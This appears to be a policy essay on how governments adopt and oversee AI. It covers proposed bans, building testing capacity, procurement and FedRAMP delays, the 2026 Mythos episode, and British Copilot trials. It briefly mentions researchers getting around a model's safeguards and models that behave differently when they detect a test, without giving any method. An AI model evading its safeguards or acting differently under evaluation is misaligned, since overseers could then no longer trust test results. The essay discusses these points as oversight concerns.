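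AI Now would go further. Its *Roadmap for Action* proposes bans, which it considers easier to enforce than audits and risk assessments. Most would apply to companies as well as governments. The proposals include bans on AI that supposedly detects emotions, on "social scoring" of people by their behaviour, and on replacing public school teachers with AI. Large general-purpose models would be prohibited in military systems, nuclear facilities and the allocation of power on the electricity grid until they pass the safety tests that engineers apply to other critical systems. AI Now also wants a right to override automated decisions, and councils of affected people with a say in whether an agency uses a system.

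*AI and the Public Sector* (2026), by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, sorts tasks by how much they vary from case to case and by whether an error would interfere with someone's rights in a way officials could not reverse. By that test, transcribing a routine meeting is very different from deciding whether to take a child into care, even if the same social worker does both. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point against rules that label a whole field "high-risk". Benefits work, for example, includes both deciding claims and turning scanned letters into text.

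For uses between these extremes, governments could follow France. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, a 2016 French law requires the state to tell people when it has automated a decision about them, lets them appeal to a human reviewer, and allows the public to request records about the algorithm. Such rules help the people affected find and contest mistakes, though they don't prevent them. Narayanan and Kapoor would add periodic audits, live monitoring and automatic cut-offs, because they too expect that a person who must approve every decision will end up approving them without scrutiny.

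### Preparing for a crisis without daily use

Vaintrob's main reply to the case for restraint is that agencies that delay will end up adopting AI in a rush during a crisis. But an agency can prepare for a crisis without using AI every day. Vaintrob's own proposals cover much of this preparation: experts on standby whom agencies can borrow under an existing federal law, written procedures for bringing in AI quickly, and continuous testing of the leading systems so that buyers know which to trust. An agency could also get security approval and agree on contract terms in advance, then run an exercise twice a year.

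The plan would also have to cover failures of the AI systems themselves. Vaintrob wants backups for that, including qualified staff who can step in. An agency that still does the work by hand already has those people, while one that automated early must pay to maintain skills its staff rarely use.

In some jobs, exercises can't replace experience. Someone who defends a government network needs to know how an AI tool behaves on that network before an attack begins, and can learn that only by using it regularly. Advocates of restraint can concede this without weakening their case much, since the EFF already accepts models that look for weaknesses in infrastructure. One of Vaintrob's online critics, who worried that AI could cause human extinction, also wanted the essay to focus on cyber security, testing before deployment and research into the risks.

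A standby plan helps an ordinary office less when its workload rises steadily because applicants have started using AI. The queue grows each month, but no emergency occurs to trigger the plan. An office that won't use AI to shorten the queue will need more staff or simpler forms.

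## The case for building expertise before buying tools

The arguments for speed and for restraint are both about how officials should use AI in their own work. Supporters of a third position, focused on oversight, want governments to first build up the bodies that test and regulate frontier models. They care much less about how soon a passport office buys an AI assistant.

### What an overseer needs

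An overseer of AI companies needs skilled staff, access to the companies' models, legal powers and secure computers. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way are the scarcest of these, and that this expertise has increasingly moved to private companies. Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST.

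Government access to frontier models is fragile because it depends on the companies' goodwill. By May 2026 Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, evaluate models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But the companies still decide whether to grant access for each release, and they do so under non-disclosure agreements. Nguyen and colleagues want them to commit to several years of access, including to models they use only internally.

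An overseer needs legal powers to demand information that a company would rather withhold, and to make the company fix a fault or delay a release. It also needs secure computers, because early access to every lab's models would make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

A chatbot licence does not give a government expertise in frontier AI. An official who uses ChatGPT at work sees the same finished product as other customers and learns very little about how OpenAI trained it or what went wrong in testing.

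### Keeping options open

Winter and Bullock (2026) make the fullest argument for this position in *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well if it becomes necessary.

The case for building expertise first rests on four assumptions. AI might transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and might do so within ten years. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. Governments will have to oversee them to some degree, because they will have military uses. And it takes years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and write workable legal powers, so a government that waits for clear evidence of danger will start too late.

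Winter and Bullock oppose early rules because governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. California's vetoed safety bill, SB 1047, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models a law covers, because an agency can update a definition much faster than a legislature.

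The "radical" part of Winter and Bullock's proposal is that governments should spend almost without limit on this capacity. They think even a 5 percent chance of improving such a large transition would justify the cost. But someone who thinks that AI in every ministry has a 5 percent chance of helping could use the same argument to demand unlimited spending on adoption. And if money is no obstacle, a government can pay for oversight and adoption at once. The better reason to put oversight first is the shortage of people, because an engineer who spends the year installing chatbots can't spend it testing models.

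### What a government would learn

Most of the measures in *Radical Optionality* would give the government information, and each would reveal something different.

An agency could learn what the labs already know about their models by requiring them to report it. The Biden administration proposed a rule requiring developers of the most advanced models to report their safety test results and how they protected their models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have sent one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it. California and New York instead require companies to publish their safety policies, which lets outside researchers examine them too, but companies can't publish trade secrets. Neither approach shows whether a lab's tests were any good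 or whether it followed its own policy, so Winter and Bullock would add audits later.

Whistleblower protection would help a government learn what a company had left out of its reports. Employees need a law against retaliation and a secure way to reach an office that can handle sensitive information. California's SB 53 protects only staff whose job involves catastrophic risk. A bill in Congress would also protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger even when nobody has broken the law. That could easily happen with AI. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have legally released such a model without warning.

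Sharing information would let agencies use each other's findings. Britain's AISI already shares results from its tests of unreleased models with its American counterpart. Winter and Bullock want similar channels between agencies in the same government, because nobody can set up secure ones in the middle of an emergency. They also want the government to assure labs that exchanging safety information does not break competition law.

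Government testing would provide first-hand evidence and give officials practice in judging models. Winter and Bullock want Congress to write the Commerce Department's testing centre into law and fund it properly.

The list doesn't include giving officials AI tools, but one item depends on government purchasing. Winter and Bullock suggest requiring labs to have good security to receive federal grants and contracts. A government that buys nothing from the labs would lose that leverage, so oversight and adoption are partly linked.

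### Assessors outside the civil service

Governments struggle to hire the experts this plan needs. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most federal workers, and senior researchers at least five times as much, according to *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* by the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy research group. The Federation suggests getting around the cap with a federally funded research and development centre. The government pays for such a centre, but a university, non-profit or company runs it and can offer higher salaries. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds Mars rovers, is one example. A small AI centre with dozens of researchers might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, but recent centres have taken about 18 months to set up.

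Existing research centres could start sooner. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists proposes using them under Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary government assessments of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director helps set the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. Under the proposal, a developer would give its model to a centre, whose staff would test it on isolated computers and report whether it exceeded the threshold, fell short or the tests were inconclusive. The NSA's director would still decide, but with a written record from people who had not set the standard.

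The full memo, reprinted in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, puts the cost at $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. For that money, the centres would initially run about 15 to 30 evaluations a year. They would take no money from AI developers, which would give them real independence from the labs, but they would have much less from the military, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would pay for the work. The memo acknowledges that the centres are "not perfectly insulated" but calls them a significant improvement on the current arrangement.

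The Federation of American Scientists' other proposal relies on private auditors. A company that wants an outside assessment now chooses its own assessor. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded evaluators to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took their fees from the issuers whose securities they rated. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and decide which auditor examines which company. Auditors would then have less reason to please the companies they examine. But the fees are opt-in, so a company with something to hide could stay out unless a law or its customers forced it to join.

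Some evaluators would rather work inside the labs. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking every frontier company to admit several outside organisations. Under its conditions, AI companies could not own the evaluators, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on what they found. Bak-Coleman objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that many of the Forum's member organisations share funders and former staff with the industry. The letter would do little about those ties beyond requiring evaluators to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest.

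Governments can't avoid the hiring problem entirely by using outsiders, because someone has to judge whether an auditor is competent and honest. Winter and Bullock point out that even the best-known proposals for private regulation of AI assume a capable public office that licenses the private regulators. That office could be much smaller than one that did all the testing itself.

### Publicly built models

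A government could also learn about AI by paying for a model of its own. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built one called Apertus with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. They trained it on a public supercomputer and published the weights, the training code and a description of the training data. Singapore's Pair and Britain's Humphrey, by contrast, are government software built on companies' models.

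A ministry can run Apertus on its own machines, so sensitive documents stay there and no supplier can raise the price or withdraw the model. The team that built it also knows from experience how data and training choices affect a model's behaviour, which OpenAI's customers can't learn from using ChatGPT. But that team works mainly in universities, so a regulator benefits from its experience only if it can hire or borrow the people. A ministry that only downloads a model with published weights can control how it runs, but doesn't gain the experience of building one.

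Apertus is not a frontier model. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and testing it reveals little about the dangers of much stronger systems. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that building an industry-scale model from scratch costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and notes that researchers can do most evaluation work on models that someone else has trained. A public model is therefore a reasonable choice for translating or summarising confidential papers and good for training specialists, but it is a poor substitute for access to the labs' own models.

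### Adoption only where AI is the job

A more moderate version would encourage early adoption only in the agencies that deal with AI. The Commerce Department's testers have to use the models they test, and CISA's staff need to know what an attacker with the latest model can do. Vaintrob's list of agencies that should go first includes many of the same bodies, but also the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, which oversee AI only indirectly.

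A policy of building AI expertise in government is hard to confine to a few agencies. A bank examiner has to judge a lender's credit model, and a medicines regulator has to assess trial data that a company has analysed with AI. As companies use AI for more of their work, more regulators need to understand it, so a policy that begins with three or four agencies could soon cover dozens. It would still leave out offices that only process forms.

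### Learning without daily use

Supporters of adoption object that officials can't understand AI from briefings. Someone who has never used a model may not realise how convincing its mistakes are or how much better it has become since last year. They may then write rules that are already out of date.

This is a good argument for giving regulators the tools, but a few hundred licences would be enough. Daily use teaches people how a model behaves on ordinary tasks, but not how to judge whether its safeguards would survive a determined attack or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. People learn those things by running tests. Winter and Bullock make a similar argument about oversight in general, that agencies become good at handling information about AI by collecting and analysing it. They offer no measurements to support this, but collecting and analysing information is at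 least practice at an overseer's job.

Daily use matters more when the danger comes from how an organisation uses AI. An inspector who has seen colleagues approve a model's recommendations without reading them will know to look for the same habit in a hospital or an insurance company, and a test of the model alone would miss it.

### Warnings that nobody can act on

A skilled testing unit might also find a danger that the rest of the government fails to deal with. Nguyen and colleagues write that no wider system yet exists to turn test results into changes in how companies deploy their models.

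The American government acted very quickly against two AI models in June 2026, but it did not show that it could act well. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. Within about a day, the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it had to shut both models down for everyone, and Fable 5 stayed offline for 18 days. According to Anthropic, the order gave no details of the security concern.

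Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a trusted way to check such a claim and the lack of a proportionate remedy. More AI assistants at the Commerce Department would have provided neither. A good testing unit could have checked the claim, but the department would still have needed a legal power milder than a ban. Rasser therefore wants Congress to create a review agency with emergency powers designed for AI.

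Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers out of their plan because they fear that a government would abuse them, and they think the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in their contract dispute shows how. Under their plan, a government would therefore learn a lot about a danger but might have to wait for Congress to act, and by their count only 27 bills became law in 2023. Their best answer is the conditional rule, which a regulator writes in advance and which takes effect only if, say, a model passes a certain threshold in testing. But someone still has to choose the threshold before anyone knows much about the danger, and they think governments are bad at that kind of prediction.

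Politics could also weaken the experts. When Bullock (2026) published a shorter version of the argument in July, one reader replied that the Supreme Court had just ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices privacy and other consumer issues. The president can now fire its commissioners at will, and the reader thought this would make it very difficult to build an expert staff there. The Federation of American Scientists cites the same ruling as a reason to use accredited private auditors, although their clearinghouse would also answer to the government.

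Some warnings require repairs that a regulator or testing unit can't make. If testers discover that a new model can break into common software, they can ask the developer to delay its release, but hospitals, water companies and tax offices still have to repair their systems before another company releases a similar model. Many of them mainly need more engineers and newer computers, but if attackers use AI to find flaws faster than people can fix them, these organisations will need AI too.

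## How far governments lag, and what slows them down

The US government publishes a list of its agencies' uses of AI. Brookings counted 710 entries in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025, 69 percent more than in 2024. The number of agencies reporting rose from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025. Of the projects whose stage agencies reported, nearly 60 percent were at the pilot stage or earlier. If the same share applies to the other projects, agencies had around 1,450 AI systems in operation.

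The 13 agencies with more than 15,000 employees supplied 76 percent of the entries in 2025, up from 69 percent the year before. Their average rose from 114 uses to 211. The average for midsize agencies rose from 32 to 48, and for agencies with fewer than 1,000 employees it rose only from four to five.

These averages don't account for agency size, so small agencies may not be as far behind as they seem. An agency with 500 employees and five AI uses has one use per hundred employees, while the Department of Veterans Affairs reported about 370 uses for more than 400,000 employees, or fewer than one per thousand. But the averages may leave out the small agencies with the least AI, because only 11 small agencies reported anything.

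Agencies compile their own lists of AI uses and interpret the instructions differently. Some offices entered statistical programming languages such as R, and some entered the same tool several times for different teams. OMB clarified its guidance in 2024 and 2025, which probably explains part of the growth. Many entries have no permanent identification number, so it is hard to tell whether last year's pilot became a working system or ended. The Defense Department doesn't have to report, so the lists omit GenAI.mil, which has well over a million users. They also omit whatever DOGE deployed. An entry may be an assistant for a whole department or a program that one analyst runs once a month. The lists are decent evidence that agencies are trying more AI, but they don't reliably measure how much work agencies do with it.

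### Comparing agencies with companies

The Census Bureau regularly asks American firms whether they use AI. About 10 percent said they did in autumn 2025, and about 18 percent at the end of that year, after the bureau widened the question from producing goods and services to any part of the business. Most American firms are very small, so these figures are a poor benchmark for large federal agencies. Every large agency has reported uses of AI since 2023, which puts the federal government far ahead by this measure.

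Surveys of individual workers are a better guide because they count people instead of organisations. Use at some agencies is now well above the 28 percent of American adults that Vaintrob cited. Over 70 percent of staff at the Office of Personnel Management use a language model, and about one in six of the Pentagon's 3 million people use GenAI.mil almost daily. But these are the agencies' own counts, and leaders at both have pushed AI hard, so the figures don't represent the whole civil service.

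The available figures don't show whether the gap between government and business is growing, because the government figures count software projects and the business figures count firms. Use in government has risen steeply since Vaintrob predicted a widening gap in April 2025, but use in companies has risen too. The prediction looks doubtful for chat assistants, because a large part of the federal workforce now has the same products as private employees. It may still hold for reorganising work around AI. The large share of government projects that are pilots is consistent with that, but companies run many pilots too, and a fair comparison would also need the failure rate of company pilots.

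### How soon a new model arrives

Governments can now get access to a new model very soon after its release. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) reached federal users in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use GPT-5.6 | Time from public release |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Selected partners | 13 days before |
| 9 July | The general public | – |
| 10 July | Agencies with ChatGPT Enterprise | 1 day |
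| Late July | All staff at the Department of Health and Human Services | 2 to 3 weeks |
| 24 August | Agencies building software on Amazon's government cloud | 46 days |

The 10 July date comes from an OpenAI spokesperson quoted by Kelley. News of the government release appeared only in August, which made the wait look longer than it was. The health department got several of the models, including Sol, the most capable. Amazon's cloud got only the two smaller ones, Terra and Luna, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

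Agencies got GPT-5.6 so fast because FedRAMP approves a cloud service rather than each model inside it, and it had already approved ChatGPT Enterprise in April 2026. OpenAI could therefore add the new model to a service that agencies were already allowed to buy. The longer wait was for the service itself, which FedRAMP approved two years and eight months after companies could first buy it in August 2023. In the meantime, agencies could use some of OpenAI's models through Microsoft's government cloud.

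The Pentagon took longer to add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil. OpenAI announced the plan on 9 February 2026 in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. By June the company expected to start in early July (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'*). ChatGPT arrived on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement. No single number describes the government's lag, because the same company's product took one day to reach some federal users and nearly seven months to reach others.

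All these dates concern models that OpenAI had decided to release, and labs keep stronger ones for internal use. An executive order of June 2026 partly addresses that gap with a voluntary framework. It gives the government access to some frontier models up to 30 days before the labs' other trusted partners get them, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). If a lab had used a model internally for four months before those partners got it, the government would still start about three months behind, even with the full 30 days. Early access for a testing team also doesn't mean that any agency is using the model in its work.

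### From budget request to daily use

An agency that wants more than a ready-made chat assistant has to budget for it, and agencies begin preparing their budgets about a year and a half before the fiscal year starts, according to Brookings. The 2027 fiscal year began on 1 October 2026, so agencies were deciding what to ask for around April 2025. The best model's score on Epoch AI's index has recently risen by 14 points a year. At that pace, it rises 21 points in 18 months, slightly more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. An agency can avoid naming a model in its request, but it still has to guess what AI will cost and which jobs it will be able to do.

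The Technology Modernization Fund, which GSA runs with OMB, can provide money outside this cycle. It has supported more than 60 projects at 34 agencies, and it put $51 million into AI-related ones after a call for proposals two years ago. The State Department got $18.2 million of that to use generative AI in diplomacy. But applicants have to write detailed multi-year plans, and they generally have to repay the award from later savings or budgets, so an agency that doesn't know whether an AI project will save money has good reason not to apply.

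Licences for chat assistants are no longer much of a financial obstacle. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its licence fee for agencies, normally $15 per user per month (*Expanding AI access and cyber defense for federal, state, local, and tribal governments*). Agencies still pay half price for usage, and they must also pay people to train staff and connect the model to agency records.

The next obstacle is the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for inviting bids, comparing them and writing contracts. When the White House asked in 2025 which rules were holding AI back, respondents said these procedures make it hard to change a product quickly. Companies that sell to the government have an interest in answering that way, and their comments don't measure the delay. The complaint is still plausible, because a product specified in detail can be out of date before the agency signs the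 contract.

A cloud product then needs FedRAMP's approval and the agency's own authority to operate. The authority to operate is based on an assessment at one point in time, and a major change to the system usually requires a new assessment. The quick arrival of GPT-5.6 suggests that FedRAMP doesn't treat every new model as a major change, but an agency's own security office may be stricter. An office that reassessed a product with every new model could easily do so several times a year.

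After approval, the agency needs data that the model can use. A chatbot that helps with drafting needs hardly any, but a system that prepares benefit decisions may have to combine an old database with scanned letters and records from another department. Brookings lists outdated technology and poor data governance among the known obstacles but doesn't estimate how much delay they cause, so it is hard to compare them with slow buying. An agency that wants to survey users to improve a public tool may also have to wait, because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires advance approval for many such surveys. Approval takes six to nine months, and the labs can replace the model the survey asks about in that time.

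Agencies also need people who can do this work. The share of technical job advertisements mentioning AI rose from zero in 2016 to about 8 percent in 2024, when agencies posted 318 such advertisements. Between the start of 2025 and Brookings' report in April 2026, they posted only 160 for full-time jobs requiring AI expertise. Advertisements are an imperfect measure, since an agency may hire a machine-learning engineer as a "data scientist" and never mention AI. But the drop is large, and it came as the administration was telling agencies to adopt AI faster.

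The staff cuts of 2025 may have removed some of the government's most recently hired AI experts. At least a quarter of the AI jobs advertised since 2016 dated from 2024 or later, so many hires would still have been on probation. Probation can last up to three years and makes dismissal easier. Nobody has published how many of these hires left. The administration then launched the US Tech Force, which aimed to hire 1,000 technologists for two years each. By May 2026 it had hired 10, according to the headline of Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026).

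Managers then have to let these people change something, even though a manager risks blame for a failure and gains little from a success. Technologists who had expanded a pilot told Brookings it mattered that their supervisor explicitly gave them room to experiment. They also said White House directives had often given them cover. These interviews have a bias, because people whose pilots succeeded may remember a helpful boss more readily than an easy contract. But they help explain how two agencies with the same rules can use the same product very differently.

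### What the reforms changed

The clearest improvement is in FedRAMP. By mid-2024 it had approved fewer than 350 cloud services in ten years and averaged fewer than 50 a year (FedRAMP, 2025). More than 75 services were waiting for its review. At least one agency had already authorised each of them, so the delay mainly affected other agencies that wanted to use them. Approval took over a year on average. By August 2025 it took about five weeks (GSA, 2025), and FedRAMP finished the fiscal year with 144 approvals and no backlog.

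The five weeks cover only part of the wait. FedRAMP (2025) calls its own figure of under 30 days "final review time". A company may spend many months preparing its application before that review, and an agency decides on its own authority to operate afterwards. The reform removed most of a long queue at one stage, so a buyer's total wait fell by less than the headline figures suggest.

Most of those approvals in 2025 came through the traditional process. FedRAMP had also begun a new one, called 20x, which replaces much of the paperwork with automated evidence that a company's security measures work. Under 20x a company doesn't need an agency sponsor or a separate government version of its product, two requirements that had made applying expensive for young companies. The first pilot had 26 submissions and produced an initial 12 approvals, all at the lowest security level. OpenAI used 20x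 to get ChatGPT Enterprise approved at the moderate level, which covers sensitive but unclassified information.

FedRAMP finalised the 20x rules only in June 2026 (Bennet 2026, *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification*). In November the AI search company Perplexity became the first to complete the full process at roughly the old moderate level (Will 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). It is too early to know whether 20x will be as quick for a company with a more complex product, or whether it will find weaknesses as well as the old process did.

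FedRAMP's old process was slow but not always strict. In 2024 its reviewers complained that Microsoft had not provided proper security documentation for a large cloud product, and they could not vouch for its safety. FedRAMP approved it anyway (Dudley and Burke, 2026, *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"*). Advocates of restraint therefore can't assume that a longer review protects anyone. But a process that approves products within weeks could let a poorly secured one into many agencies before anyone notices, and approval times won't show whether this has happened.

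Purchasing has changed too. In April 2025 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation to remove most of what the law doesn't require, and agencies began using the new text that year. OneGov's shared terms probably help small agencies most, because they have few contracting staff. The time saved by either change is much less clear than for FedRAMP, because there are no comparable figures for how long it takes to get from an agency's request to a signed contract.

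### Agencies and Anthropic's Mythos

The reforms did little for agencies that wanted Anthropic's cybersecurity model in 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April but did not release it publicly, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model to more than 40 companies and organisations so that they could repair their systems first. Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA was not among them, although Anthropic had briefed the agency on what the model could do.

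The NSA was already using Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), even though its parent department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic and had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Civilian agencies had to wait. That month the federal chief information officer told Cabinet departments that OMB was setting up protections so they could start using the model, but gave no date, according to a Bloomberg story in the Miami Herald. An OMB official then said this did not give agencies access, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB's examination of Mythos is 'not giving access to anything to agencies'* (2026).

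By early June many agencies' technology chiefs were angry with the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cyber policy. Five people described the problem anonymously in Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026). One complained that the chiefs were "arbitrarily blocked" while private companies used Mythos, and that anyone who wanted to deal further with Anthropic faced a general prohibition. Another said nobody had briefed the chiefs. Anthropic had held its own briefings for them in May.

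CISA got full access to Mythos Preview around 10 June but still had no clear guidance on how to use it, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. That was about nine weeks after Anthropic announced the model. Officials were also discussing whether CISA should use Mythos to scan other agencies' networks, according to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026). This would have made sense for small agencies, which may not have anyone who can run such a scan.

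Later that month, parts of the NSA lost access to a newer version, Mythos 5, when Anthropic shut it down in response to the Commerce Department's export order. Some analysts learned on a Friday that they would lose the model, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weak points, had been using Mythos through Anthropic's early-access programme and also lost it. The NSA may still have been able to use older versions under earlier agreements.

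Losing Mythos mattered because the model was apparently good at finding security holes. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. A US official later disputed Warner's account and said the work was an authorised test of internal networks. Either way, the NSA was using Mythos to test its own defences when a decision elsewhere in the government ended its access.

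The Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for around 100 organisations on 26 June. Its letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the licence requirement for a list of named entities. The department lifted the remaining controls four days later. By 7 July, CISA was reportedly using Mythos to look for bugs in government code (Stanciuc, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*, 2026).

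### Which delays procurement reform could have removed

Procurement reform would have done very little to shorten the main delays in the Mythos episode. Anthropic decided who got the model first, so a faster contract would not have given CISA earlier access. The civilian agencies then needed a White House decision that no purchasing officer could make. The export order took Mythos 5 away from people who already had it. The Pentagon's label does operate through contracts, but it excludes a supplier deliberately, so cutting paperwork would not have removed it.

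Slow security approval might have become the next obstacle if the White House had said yes in April, but most agencies never got far enough to find out. The episode is also weak evidence about ordinary software. Mythos was dangerous and in short supply, so officials had reasons to hesitate that don't apply to an assistant that summarises letters.

Even unlimited access would have left much of the work undone. An agency has to check each flaw that the model reports, decide how urgent it is, repair the software and make sure the repair hasn't broken anything else. One of the people who spoke to Washington Technology warned that Mythos was no "magical silver bullet" for this reason. Some technology chiefs worked with companies to speed up their repairs instead of waiting for Mythos. CISA had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber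 agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). If a model finds many more flaws and fewer people are left to handle them, the list of unrepaired flaws grows.

ChatGPT Enterprise is a much better example for those who blame procurement. It was on sale and agencies wanted it, but they had to wait until 2026 for FedRAMP to approve it. A quicker and cheaper process could have removed a good part of that delay, though OpenAI also had to decide that the federal market was worth the effort of applying. The Pentagon's delay is harder to classify, because the department had chosen the product by February and may have spent the following months on security, engineering or contract terms.

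Procurement reform helps most with products that companies already sell to everyone. Vaintrob's most urgent cases, such as defending networks against a new kind of attack, are more likely to involve models that labs release cautiously or not at all. To use those models, agencies need an agreement with the lab and someone in the White House with the authority to decide quickly.

### Buying AI in Britain

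British departments buy under the Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, which lets a buyer design its own competition in stages. A department can ask several suppliers to build a prototype, drop the weak ones and negotiate with the rest. For ordinary cloud software, it can avoid a full tender by using G-Cloud, a catalogue of services whose suppliers have already accepted standard terms.

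Britain has no equivalent of FedRAMP, so each department assesses cloud services itself, using 14 security principles published by the National Cyber Security Centre. A supplier doesn't have to wait in a central queue before its first sale, but ten departments may each ask it the same questions. The American system is meant to prevent that repetition, but does so only to the extent that agencies rely on FedRAMP's work instead of repeating it before granting their own approval.

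Britain still has the other problems despite these different rules. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that an estimated 28 percent of central government's computer systems were outdated, and that about half of the digital and data jobs advertised in 2024 had gone unfilled. This suggests that making software easier to buy does little to relieve a government's shortage of usable data and skilled people. However, Britain is only one country, and it publishes no approval times to compare with FedRAMP's five weeks.

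### What would settle the question

OneGov could help test how much procurement slows adoption. Every federal agency can now buy the same assistants on the same terms, so differences in price and contract can't explain why one agency uses them heavily and another hardly at all. For the test to work, GSA would have to publish each agency's monthly active users and the dates it signed up and gave security approval. If use rises quickly nearly everywhere after approval, procurement was probably the main obstacle. If it rises only where managers train people and change how they work, the problem lies mostly with staff and management.

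To measure deeper adoption, agencies would need to record when each project got its money, contract, security approval and usable data, and when staff began to rely on it. They would have to include abandoned projects, or the averages would leave out the worst delays. A survey that asked people in the same occupation the same questions, such as accountants at the tax agency and at private firms, would show whether the lag in use is growing.

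Adding up the delays would not be enough, because some overlap. Suppose an agency needs seven months to clean up its records and three months for a security review, and does both at once. Cutting the review to a week would not bring the launch forward. If the records were already clean when the review began, the same cut would save nearly three months. The dates would have to show which step each project was waiting for, and the federal inventory doesn't record that.

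## Whether AI makes government work better

An agency that adopts AI may save staff time, make better decisions or get better at regulating AI companies, and success at one doesn't guarantee the others. A benefits office could write its letters in half the time and still deny benefits to people who qualify. Almost all public-sector trials have studied time savings, and most of those relied on staff's own estimates.

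### Trials of office assistants

Between September and December 2024, the British government gave 20,000 officials in 12 organisations a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. Users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). That would come to 13 days per person over a full working year.

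The figure comes from a survey near the end of the trial. Users picked a range for their daily time saving, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The Government Digital Service averaged the midpoints, counting "more than an hour" as 60 minutes. Nobody timed the work, and there was no comparison group. The 7,115 people who replied were probably keener than average, since only 2 percent of them had not used Copilot, while usage records show that about 20 percent of licence holders were inactive in a typical month. If everyone who didn't reply saved nothing, the average across all 20,000 would be about nine minutes. That assumption is too harsh, but it shows how much the result depends on who answered. A minister nevertheless said the experiment had a "robust methodology" (UK Parliament, 2025).

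The Department for Work and Pensions published a more careful British study, *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, in January 2026. The department surveyed 1,716 staff who had Copilot and 2,535 who didn't, and adjusted for differences in their jobs, backgrounds and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. This is probably an average per task, because the department also reports savings of 26 minutes on searching for information and 25 minutes on email, and the total could be 19 minutes only if Copilot slowed other tasks down. Users also rated the quality of their work about half a point higher than non-users did, on a seven-point scale.

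The Department for Work and Pensions' survey of its Copilot trial is the best of the British surveys because it has a comparison group, but it still relies on what staff reported. Licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and the department had no measurements from before the trial. Adjusting for enthusiasm removes only the bias that the questionnaire captured. The trial also left out Jobcentres, where staff deal with claimants, so it doesn't show whether Copilot helps with the department's main business.

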